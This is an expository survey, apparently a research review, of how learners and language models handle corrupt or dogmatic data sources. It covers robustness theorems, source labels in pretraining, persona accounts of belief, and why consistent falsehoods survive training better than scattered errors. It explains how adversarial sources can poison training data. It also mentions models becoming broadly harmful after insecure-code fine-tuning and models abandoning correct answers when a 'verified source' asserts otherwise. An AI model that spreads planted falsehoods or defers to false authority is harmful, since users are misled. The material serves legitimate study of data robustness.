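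Pooling data with other sources doesn't always improve the guarantee. With s(n) = 1/√n, the bound for one honest source used alone is 2/√m. Pooling ten sources lowers it to 1.27/√m if one is corrupt but raises it to 2.56/√m if three are. With three corrupt sources, then, the owner of an honest source has a better guarantee using it alone. An outside learner doesn't have that option, because it doesn't know which source is honest.

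Grouping documents by source helps because small differences are easier to see across a hundred documents than in one. Suppose a learner wants to know whether honest sources give B 20% or 30% of the time. If the learner pools all the documents, an adversary can make one case look like the other by changing 10% of them. If the learner keeps them grouped, an honest source with 100 documents will contain about 20 Bs in one case and about 30 in the other, give or take four or five. These ranges overlap so little that the adversary would have to replace about three quarters of the sources to make the two cases look the same.

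In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) quantified this advantage for learners that estimate frequencies. With a corrupt share *a*, a learner that ignores the grouping can't guarantee an error below about *a*, while one that uses it can reduce the error to an amount proportional to a/√m. Their methods took exponential time. In *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) give a method that runs in polynomial time and comes within a factor of √(log(1/a)) of the same accuracy.

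### Why more small sources don't help

The advantage disappears if each source contributes only one document, because the learner then has nothing to group.

Having a few documents per source gives the learner some protection, but adding more sources of the same size doesn't bring the error to zero. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any method there is a case in which the error exceeds a/(8m) with probability above 1 in 20, where a is the fraction of sources that are corrupt and m is the number of documents per source. This holds regardless of the number of sources. The proof uses a question so rare that the sources mentioning it usually don't outnumber the corrupt ones. For each honest source that mentions it, a corrupt source publishes a copy with the answer reversed. The learner then sees pairs of sources that match except for their opposite answers, and can't tell which source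 in each pair is the copy.

For a = 0.3 and m = 10, this bound is only about 0.004. An average error this small hardly matters, but the learner may be completely wrong about the rare question. More documents from each source would help, because more of the honest sources would then mention the question and the adversary would not have enough sources to copy them.

### When most of the data is untrusted

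If half of the sources say A and half say B, the data don't favour either side. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) therefore use list-decodable learning, which Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. The learner produces a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. This can work even when honest data are a small minority. Corrupt data that resemble the honest data do little harm, and corrupt data that look very different form a separate cluster, which adds another candidate to the list.

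Listing possible answers achieves nothing for one question with two answers, since the list "A or B" always contains the right one. It becomes useful when a learner faces many questions together. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2^1000 possible sets of answers, and narrowing these to ten would be enormous progress.

The learner still needs a way to choose among the ten candidates on its list. Charikar and colleagues propose the semi-verified model, in which the learner also receives a few data points that someone has checked. The number of checked points it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The reader described in the previous section couldn't rule out a world in which honest writers are usually wrong and every answer is reversed, but a few checked answers would settle the question.

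The share of honest data can be surprisingly small. In Meister and Valiant's *A Data Prism* (2017), each evaluator answers *r* yes-or-no questions chosen at random from a large set. If honest evaluators make independent mistakes with probability *p*, the learner can recover nearly all the answers when the honest share is above

1 / (2 − 2p)^r,

given some checked answers, whose number doesn't depend on how many questions there are. With ten questions each and no mistakes, the threshold is 1 in 1,024. With the running example's 20% error rate, it is about 1 in 110.

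For example, with r = 3, each set of three questions has eight possible combinations of answers. If p = 0.2, the threshold is 24.4%, and an honest evaluator gets all three right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Above the threshold, the right combination therefore appears on more than 0.244 × 0.512 = 12.5% of the answer sheets for those questions. At least one of the eight combinations must appear on 12.5% or less, so the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every set of three questions leaves only a limited number of substantially different answer sets, and the learner uses the checked answers to choose one. Below the threshold, dishonest evaluators can make all eight combinations equally common, and the data then contain no information about which is right.

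The obstacle is the amount of data required. Learning from *n* questions takes about n^r evaluators. For a thousand questions, that is a billion evaluators if r = 3 and 10^30 if r = 10. The number of checked answers doesn't depend on *n*, but in the paper's fast algorithm it grows as 4^r, a factor of about a million at r = 10. The paper also describes a slower method that needs far fewer checked answers.

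Earlier methods for finding the centre of a cloud of data points gave short lists of candidates, but even the best candidate could be quite far off. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a longer list can include a candidate within any desired error ε of the true centre when the honest points follow a normal distribution. If *g* is the honest share, the list needs about exp(log²(1/g)/ε²) entries, up to a constant in the exponent, and no method can do with fewer. If a quarter of the data is honest and that constant is 1, an error of half a standard deviation takes about 2,000 candidates, and half that error takes about 2 × 10^13. The number of checked points needed to choose among the candidates grows much more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the list's length.

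### From the theorems to web text

The multi-source guarantee requires fewer than half of the sources to be corrupt, but sources are hard to count on the web because one organisation can run many sites. If one of the three corrupt sources in the earlier example published under six names, the learner would count eight corrupt sources against seven honest ones, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Counting sources correctly therefore requires knowing which sites have a common origin, and web addresses only partly reveal this.

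The theorem also assumes that all honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution, which is false of web text. A rule that gets only medical questions wrong makes many errors on a medical journal and almost none on a sports site, so the method would place the two sources far apart even if both were perfectly accurate. On a general corpus, the method might well discard the journal because most other sources don't resemble it. Comparing sources only on questions they share would avoid this but leave fewer documents for each comparison.

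Honest sources can also differ in their answers to the same question. Qiao and Valiant allow each honest source's frequencies to differ from the true ones by up to *h*. For a question with two answers, their lower bound on the error in the estimated frequency of B works out at

h + a / √(8m),

and it holds even with infinitely many sources. With 50 documents per source, a tenth of the sources corrupt and honest sources up to five percentage points off, the bound is 5.5 points. Five of these come from the honest sources, which may all lean the same way, and only half a point comes from the corrupt ones. For a corpus of large outlets, a slant that all the honest outlets share could therefore do more damage than a minority of dogmatic ones. More data won't reveal it, because the learner has nothing unslanted to compare them with.

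One common answer may also be the wrong goal when sources differ in audience and subject. Konstantinov and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Mingda Qiao on honest sources that cover different questions but agree on the right answers. A learner can robustly find a good rule for each source separately, but not a single rule for all of them. This impossibility result concerns worst cases and doesn't show that ordinary training produces a separate answer for each source.

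Most sources on the web are also small, and many have only one or two pages on a given question, far too few for the comparisons the theorems rely on. The learner could judge a site's general reliability by combining its pages on many questions, but that only helps if a site that is dogmatic about one question also looks unusual on others. An outlet that reports sport and weather accurately but repeats a fixed line about one war would look mostly honest.

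In other respects the theorems are too pessimistic. The adversary in the proofs knows the learner's method and every honest document, and matches the number of wrong answers to the number of right ones. A real outlet doesn't know how many honest documents discuss a question and has no reason to aim for a tie. The distribution of questions is also a worst case. If a source with a 10% share spread its documents evenly over all questions, a majority vote would still give A every time. Real dogmatic sources are probably between these two extremes, since they tend to concentrate on a few subjects but don't adjust their output to anyone else's.

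Keeping source labels is still worthwhile despite these qualifications, because they take little space to store and a learner can always ignore them. Developers who shuffle documents together without labels are in nearly the same position as the learner trained on merged data, which Konstantinov and colleagues proved vulnerable. In the proof, though, a corrupt example looks exactly like an honest one apart from its answer. Real documents often contain cues to their origin, so a model may be able to work out some of the grouping from the text.

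## What next-token training converges to when sources disagree

The learners in the last two sections had to find out whether A or B is true, but pretraining only requires a language model to predict text. When sources in the corpus contradict one another, the best possible predictor gives different answers in different contexts.

### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the documents containing a certain context continue with B and the rest continue with A. A model that gives B a probability of *r* then has an average log loss of

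L(r) = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this curve is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for B equals the share of times B follows that context in the corpus. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves the same result for any number of possible next words, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

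In the running example with a dogmatic source at e = 0.4, 52% of documents give B. A model that gives B a probability of 0.52 has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives B a probability of 0.2, as if all the documents came from honest sources, has a loss of 0.94. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a much higher loss of 2.40, even though A is true.

According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), training should reach this optimum given enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, so the optimum is best treated as an ideal limit.

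### One answer for each source

Context usually contains some information about who is writing. If *x* is the context, *y* the continuation and *s* the source, the rules of probability give

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) P(y | x, s),

where the sum runs over all sources. The second factor is the probability that source *s* would continue with *y*. The first is the probability that *s* wrote the context. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the source's mixture share multiplied by the probability that the source would write such a context.

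An ideal predictor therefore uses Bayesian inference to estimate who is writing. The formula has no term for whether A is true. As data accumulate, the predictor learns more precisely what each source says, but it doesn't merge their answers into one. This is the source-dependent limit defined at the beginning.

If the context gives a probability *q* that the source is dogmatic, the ideal predictor's probability for B is

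P(B) = q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8q.

The most likely answer changes from A to B at *q* = 0.375. The naive Bayesian learner had the same threshold, but it applied to the source's share of all documents. Here *q* varies with the context, so for a single model it can be above the threshold in one conversation and below it in the next. The table shows P(B) for a large dogmatic source and a small one.

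| What the context contains | P(B) if the source's share is 40% | P(B) if its share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No cue to the source | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| A phrase twice as common in honest documents | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A phrase ten times as common in the dogmatic source | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| A masthead that only the dogmatic source uses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A heading that only honest documents use | 0.20 | 0.20 |

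The dogmatic source's share of the documents strongly affects the model's answer without a cue, but doesn't affect its answer after the source's masthead. A source with 1% of the documents can't change the default from A, but in the ideal limit the model still learns to answer B whenever the text clearly comes from that source. At 40%, the default is B, but a phrase that honest writers use just 12% more often than the dogmatic source is enough to make A the likeliest answer again.

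The model's answers also depend on how the developer generates text from it. If the developer samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the model with no cue outputs B 52% of the time. If the developer always picks the most likely answer, the model outputs B every time. With the second method, raising the source's share from 37% to 38% takes the model from never outputting B to always outputting it.

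### Why a predictor would keep track of truth

Once the predictor has learned how often each answer to a single question appears, working out that A is true doesn't improve its predictions on that question. It can help when a document makes several claims, because one claim is evidence about the source, and knowing the source helps predict the next claim.

Suppose 40% of documents come from a dogmatic source that always gives the same wrong answer to each of two questions, and the rest come from honest writers who get each question wrong independently with probability 0.2. If a document answers the first question correctly, an honest writer must have written it, so the probability of a wrong second answer is 0.2. If the first answer is wrong, the probability that the source is dogmatic rises from 0.4 to 0.77, and the probability of a wrong second answer is 0.82. Using the first answer to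 predict the second lowers the average loss on the second from 0.69 to 0.49.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this is one reason language models represent truth at all. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences with two subjects and an attribute for each, such as a country and its capital followed by a politician and a nationality. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. When there are many possible attributes, recognising whether a sequence is correct or random reduces the average prediction loss on the second attribute by only about 0.08 bits, compared with one bit if half of the sequences were random.

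The one-layer model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even when the first attribute in the sequence was false. After around 7,500 batches, a truth probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer after a false first attribute.

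A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. When the first attribute matches the memorised one, the signals from the subject and the attribute partly cancel, which leaves a shorter activation vector. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which enlarges what remains in a short vector, including the memorised answer for the second subject. The prediction is therefore sharper after a true statement than after a false one.

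In this experiment, however, "true" means the most frequent attribute, and the false attributes are random, whereas a dogmatic source repeats the same false answer. If such a source brought its false answer, B, to 52% of the documents on a question, a model using this mechanism would probably treat B as true and the correct answer, A, as a sign of an unreliable text.

There is some evidence that larger models also track truth in this way. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual statement, Llama 3 8B gave the correct last word a probability 4.55 times lower than after true sentences. Shifting the model's activations along the direction that separates true from false statements tended to raise that probability again, which suggests that a representation of truth affects the answer and that the model isn't only copying the pattern of wrong answers.

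Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, events labelled "certain-false" occurred together about twice as often as chance would predict, but the label means that the article says an event did not happen, not that the article makes a false claim.

The idea that models group sources by reliability appears earlier in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which uses "persona" for a cluster of sources that write alike and tend to be right or wrong together. The experiments tested Alpaca, an early chatbot, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe given only Alpaca's activations on the question could predict moderately well whether the answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated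 questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%.

"No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned a pattern specific to that test. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, which is better evidence that the effect extends beyond one test.

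One study trained small models on arithmetic in which named agents used either the right or the wrong meaning of each operator. When some agents were right about every operator, the model answered correctly for a reliable agent even on an operator it had never seen that agent use. When each agent was right about different operators, the model had no consistently reliable group to learn from. For the most reliable new agent, it then gave mostly wrong answers on the operator it had not seen that agent use, because the most similar agent in training was wrong about that operator. Similarly, if a dogmatic outlet resembles reliable newspapers, a model might treat it as reliable on subjects where the model has seen little of its text.

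Probes in these small models recovered the right answer at least 92% of the time and the wrong answer at least 79% of the time, whichever agent was speaking. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent. If large models do the same, a model that outputs B in one context may still have computed A.

### Labelling the source during training

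Developers can label each document with its source instead of leaving the model to infer it from style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% omitted the domains so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

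The labels also made answers depend more on the source. On a test of common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 60.9% after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The score without an address was also in the middle on the other three tests where Gao and colleagues made this comparison. This fits the mixture formula, in which a prompt without a source gets an average over sources, although accuracy needn't average the way probabilities do.

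Addresses affected the standard model much less than the labelled one. Invented addresses chosen to suit each test raised the standard model's average score by 0.1 percentage points and the labelled model's by 0.5. The Wikipedia address reduced toxic text from both models, but more from the labelled one.

Replacing every address with a random string improved general performance just as much. The labels therefore seem to help by showing which documents share a source, and they don't have to describe that source. The same information protects a learner in the multi-source theorems, although these experiments measured general performance and didn't include a dogmatic source.

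Detailed labels also sped up training more than broad ones in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). Models given full web addresses or detailed quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels with only three broad quality levels produced no noticeable speed-up. Combining addresses with detailed quality scores helped early in training, but the advantage disappeared by the end.

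Training with source labels can also make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial text from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. They trained one model without labels and others with half of the texts labelled to show one, three or all five of the choices. They gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled text and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

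After five tokens, the model trained without labels continued correctly 81% of the time, compared with 7% and 0% for the models trained with three and five labels. After 25 tokens, all of them scored between 82% and 88%, and the models trained with one or three labels did best. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture formula. Labels help a model learn what each source writes, P(y | x, s), but make it harder to learn which source a text comes from, P(s | x). A model that infers sources poorly can use what it learned about them only when the context is long enough to make the source obvious.

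All of these models had almost the same average loss on unlabelled text, and the models in Gao and colleagues' main comparison had almost the same loss on held-out text. A developer who looked only at loss would miss these differences in how well a model recognises sources. The grammar result also matters for chatbots because many questions are short. A model trained with labels might keep a dogmatic outlet's claims separate from other sources' claims in long documents but still mix them together when a user asks a single question.

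### Belief or imitation

If a model gives the answer B after the dogmatic outlet's masthead, it has correctly predicted what the outlet would write. People disagree about whether such an answer is ever a belief of the model.

Some accounts treat it as imitation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. They think attributing beliefs to a character makes sense, but attributing them to the model itself is much more doubtful. In this view, B is what the outlet's character believes. For users, the important beliefs are those of the Assistant, the character that speaks in a chatbot's replies.

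Lampinen and colleagues also interpret their results as role-play. They gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The internal measure of factuality swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. It hardly moved after an obviously science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. The model's fixed knowledge seems unlikely to have changed with every turn of the argument. But these results make it harder to show that the model has its own separate answer on such a topic, because the measure that should reveal it changes with the role.

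The experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to imitate one answer while retaining another. When challenged, their lightly fine-tuned historical characters defended 64.9% of true statements but rarely defended the false beliefs of their era. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice had a deeper effect. The model defended false claims on other subjects 56% of the time, more often than it defended ordinary truths, and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Its truth probe scores for false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28, more than five times the shift for the lightly trained characters' beliefs.

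Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while the medical training partly changes its worldview. The probes might be measuring how plausible a statement sounds, but the model's behaviour when challenged also supports this interpretation.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which case people have in mind. If a model says B only after the masthead and uses A everywhere else, imitation is the better description. If it also plans and reasons from B when nothing suggests the outlet, it believes B in the behavioural sense used here. The hardest cases are in between. Someone who reads the dogmatic outlet may ask questions in its vocabulary, which can cue the model to answer with B throughout the conversation. The advice this user gets is equally poor whether we call the model's behaviour imitation or belief.

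### The answer when no source is signalled

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't say which source it should imitate, but the form of the prompt still affects the answer, because the formula weights each source by how likely it is to write text of that form. A short factual question looks more like a quiz page or a forum post than a news report. The dogmatic source may therefore influence the default answer less than its mixture share suggests if it publishes only news reports, or more if it also publishes pages of questions and answers.

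Post-training then changes the default. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common hypothesis that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the pretraining data, so the assistant inherits values from them. If it also inherits factual claims from them, the default would depend on which speakers the assistant resembles.

In experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Their explanation is that a nineteenth-century speaker would use such names, so the training makes the model more likely to answer as that speaker and express that speaker's other beliefs.

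Training text can change an assistant's character even if the assistant doesn't appear in it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters changed the traits of assistants that resembled those characters. Context can limit such effects. Models trained to write insecure code often become harmful in other ways, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. For the same reason, training on B in documents clearly marked as the outlet's claims might affect the default less than training on B as the assistant's own answer.

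Post-training with rewards also has a known ideal solution, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. Training multiplies each answer's pretrained probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β is larger when training allows the model to move further from its pretrained behaviour. With two answers, this becomes

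new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(β(r_A − r_B)).

In the running example, the odds of A to B without a cue are 0.48 to 0.52 before post-training. A becomes the most likely answer once the exponent β(r_A − r_B) is just over 0.08, and at 3 its probability is about 95%. If the graders prefer B by the same amount, B's probability is about 96%. Post-training can therefore turn a nearly even default into a confident right or wrong answer, depending on what the human or automated graders accept as correct.

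The same reward has less effect where the pretrained model already assigns a high probability to one source. If the model gives B a probability of 99% after seeing the masthead, a reward that multiplies the odds of A by e³ (about 20) still leaves B at 83%. In this idealised calculation, a model can answer A by default and still give the dogmatic outlet's answer, B, in that outlet's own contexts.

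Post-training can weaken this dependence on context. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural value questions, such as individualism against collectivism. After a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognise which response expressed the other side. Further fine-tuning on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the models' default preference for the trained side.

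These were questions of value with no correct answer, so a factual dispute may turn out differently. The results still suggest that a model's default answer changes much sooner than its ability to represent another view. A model trained hard to answer A might eventually become worse at reporting what the dogmatic outlet says, which would hinder anyone using it to study propaganda. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found a related problem in three model families, where current post-training brought out knowledge the models already had but made them less able to adapt to unfamiliar patterns in the context.

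Post-trained models still respond strongly to some source cues. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" changed 45 to 88% of previously correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. The prompt supplied the wrong answer, so the experiment tests deference to a named source, not whether the models had learned different answers from different outlets. Still, a model's correct answer when no source is mentioned is weak evidence of what it will say when one is.

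## Why consistent falsehood survives training better than scattered error

An ideal next-token predictor gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency, so the effect of wrong answers depends on how much they agree as well as how many there are. Suppose honest writers reporting the death toll of an attack give the right number 40% of the time and otherwise give one of thirty wrong numbers, each 2% of the time. Wrong reports outnumber right ones by three to two, but the right number is still twenty times as common as any other. If a dogmatic source then supplies 28% of all documents and always gives the same one of those wrong numbers, that number appears in 29.4% of documents and the right one in 28.8%, so the predictor's most likely answer is now false. The honest writers' mistakes appear in 43% of documents, but they are spread over thirty numbers, so without the dogmatic source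 none would be more common than the right one.

*Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests the hypothesis that when errors are scattered, training might give the truth more probability than its frequency in the data warrants, because a model can learn a rule but can't predict errors that follow none. If the errors follow one consistent false rule, the model can learn that rule as easily as the true one, so the truth should get no extra probability.

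### Learning through scattered errors

There is good evidence that a model can filter out scattered errors in its training data. *Transcendence* (2024) trained transformers on public records of human chess games and found that the models could play better than the people they had learned from. Low-temperature sampling, which favors a model's most likely outputs, works like a majority vote among the players and removes mistakes that only a few of them make. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the sources' errors must be uncorrelated. A dogmatic source severely violates this condition because it repeats the same errors.

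The same problem comes up in datasets that researchers extract from scientific papers. A scanning error in one paper gives a value far from the others, and the correct values outnumber it. But a wrong value that spreads through a chain of citations can come to outnumber the correct ones. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) points out that no purely statistical method can then distinguish it from the truth. Detecting the error requires either using physics to rule the value out or tracing the copies to one origin.

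Networks can also learn a rule from very noisy data when each question appears only once, so that no majority answer exists to learn from. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks memorised the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones and did poorly on new problems. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest periodic pattern in each neuron's weights, the simplified network solved nearly all new problems, because it had learned the true rule and the memorised noise had been hiding it. *To grok or not to grok* (2023), an earlier study of the same task, found that some networks gave the true answer even to training examples with corrupted labels, especially when training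 penalised large weights.

At 80% noise, the right answer still has a probability of 20%, while each of the 112 wrong answers has 0.7%. These networks therefore succeeded when the right answer was much more likely than any single wrong one. If the wrong answers had followed a consistent rule, the right answer would have lost that advantage.

### The description-length argument

Krestnikov's hypothesis comes from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the length of this description as

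L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model *p*. The second is the number needed to record each answer *y* to a question *x* with the model's help. If the model gives an answer a probability of 1/8, recording it takes three bits, and an answer it predicts with certainty takes none. Apart from units, the second term is the log loss that training reduces.

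A training set might contain a million worked solutions to math problems, half of them right and half wrong. Recording whether each solution is right takes one bit. A model that has learned the true rule then needs no more information to reproduce the right solutions. If each wrong solution contains one of eight equally likely errors, the model needs three more bits to specify each error, or 1.5 million bits for all of them. If the wrong solutions all follow one false rule, the model needs only a description of that rule, which doesn't get longer as solutions are added.

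Krestnikov's version of the formula for two rule systems separately counts the bits needed to record which system each solution came from, which is one bit per solution in the example. A masthead would make that bit unnecessary, because the model could infer the system from the text. The rule "answer A normally, and B after this masthead" therefore describes a corpus with one dogmatic outlet very compactly.

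This argument has a gap. Scattered errors take many bits to record, but matching frequencies still gives the lowest log loss, so an ideal predictor would give the errors half of its probability. The truth gains more than its share only if a real network falls short of this ideal by learning the compact rule well and the scattered errors badly. Whether gradient descent does this is an empirical question.

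### Two ways to measure a preference for truth

Krestnikov ran more than 500 training runs, mostly on step-by-step solutions to problems in algebra, calculus and arithmetic. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, the wrong solution has an arbitrary plausible mistake in one step, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all make the same mistake, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The main models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and have 3.5 to 86 million parameters. Later runs used the newer Qwen3 design with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

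The first version of the paper, from March 2026, relied on pair accuracy, the share of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one sampled wrong solution. This measure overstates the advantage of truth when errors take many forms. Suppose a model has learned the exact frequencies in its data, with 50% for the right solution and 10% for each of five wrong ones. The right solution beats any single wrong one by 50 to 10, so pair accuracy is 100%, although the model only reproduces the frequencies in its data. Even a model that puts 20% on the right solution and 10% on each of eight wrong ones scores 100%. With a coherent rule there is only one wrong solution, so the two tie at 50 to 50. Pair accuracy would therefore differ sharply between the random and coherent conditions even if training had no bias.

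The current version, from November 2026, adds a second measure. Krestnikov lists every wrong solution the error generator could have produced and computes the correct solution's share of the total probability. A model that matches frequencies scores 50% in both conditions.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In one experiment with the smallest model, the wrong solutions followed several false rules, assigned to problems at random. Going from two rules to ten raised pair accuracy from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the correct solution's share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the first version's claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, and has also withdrawn the claims that the effect appears at every model size and that coherent errors do better than the truth.

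### What the models preferred

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. Its pair accuracy was 87.4%, about four times as far above 50%. The share was almost the same, 59.4%, with a second corpus in which each problem appears only once. The model's preference for truth over scattered errors is therefore real but modest.

Coherent errors produced no such preference. The correct solution's share was 43.5 to 48.8% on the main corpus. Part of the shortfall was due to length, because the wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When both solutions were the same length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3%, and on the second corpus it was 49.3 to 49.9%.

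The results for smaller models are harder to interpret. On the main corpus, the share under random errors was 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 44.1% at 26 million. These low shares could reflect inability rather than a preference for falsehood, because a small model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong solutions anyway. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters that had seen only correct solutions scored just 64%, where a perfect learner would score 100%. On the second corpus, the preference for truth was visible at 12 million parameters, so it is unclear how large a model must be to show it.

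Correct solutions kept their advantage over scattered errors even when they were in the minority. When each problem came with one correct solution and four random errors, a model that matched frequencies would have given the correct one 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%, or 31% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

When the errors followed a coherent rule, the models usually favoured whichever rule was more common in the training data. The smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong solution. A model that had perfectly learned both rules and their frequencies would favour the more common rule in every pair, so these small models probably hadn't fully learned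 them.

Krestnikov also tried real text, replacing names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each replacement was the same throughout the corpus, models of all four sizes gave the true paragraph a higher probability than the altered one only 45.9 to 48.7% of the time. When the replacements were random, the models favored the true paragraph about 70% of the time. A frequency-matching model would score close to 100% on this test, so the 70% figure is not evidence of a preference for truth.

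### Predictability rather than length

If description length explains these results, the correct solution's share should rise as the false system becomes longer to describe. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the largest of the four models, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively, so it didn't rise.

The rule with one constant is also an exception to the main finding. Although it was a single consistent falsehood, the correct solution beat it at every model size, with a share between 55.6% and 63.0%. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will do as well as the truth. Krestnikov doesn't know which property of this rule made the difference.

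Another experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and varied how easily a model could predict which one would appear. In most of these corpora, the wrong answer was the right one plus one of ten offsets. The table below gives the correct answer's share for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on solutions of equal length.

| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
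|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, in a way the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From three digits (418 and 474 million parameters only) | 47.6–48.8% |
| From two digits (418 and 474 million parameters only) | 48.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| For comparison, one coherent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The truth did better than its frequency in the corpus only where the models couldn't predict the error. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65% against the one wrong answer that the corpus used for a problem, so the shares of 43 to 45% don't show that models preferred the falsehood. The rest of the shortfall came from probability on other wrong answers, so these models may have been less sure of their arithmetic. Krestnikov had deleted the model weights and couldn't check this.

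Marty and colleagues found better support for description length in a different setting. Their theory predicts that a network will move from a simple rule to a complex one when the bits saved on the data exceed the extra bits in the rule. A rule that is 1,000 bits longer but saves 0.1 bits per example gives a shorter total description after 10,000 examples. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as above or below five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue, its shape was a better one, and small watermarks identified which of several environments the image came from. As data increased, the networks switched features in the predicted order.

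The theory also predicts that, with enough data, a learner will switch from a rule that works in every environment to one that first infers the environment. This is the image-recognition counterpart of a source-dependent limit. It suggests that description length influences what networks learn, but it doesn't explain why Krestnikov's models favored the truth over random errors.

Krestnikov's evidence comes from one author and mostly from synthetic mathematics, and it seems not to have been independently replicated yet. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the billion-parameter runs used only two random starts each. The network design may also matter, since a GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% when truth competed with random errors, compared with 56.8% for a Qwen3 model of about the same size.

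### Related patterns in larger models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters trivia and science questions, sampling 15 more answers whenever the first was wrong. Errors that varied between samples fell sharply with model size, but errors that stayed the same in every sample remained about as common or became slightly more so. Methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on these consistent errors.

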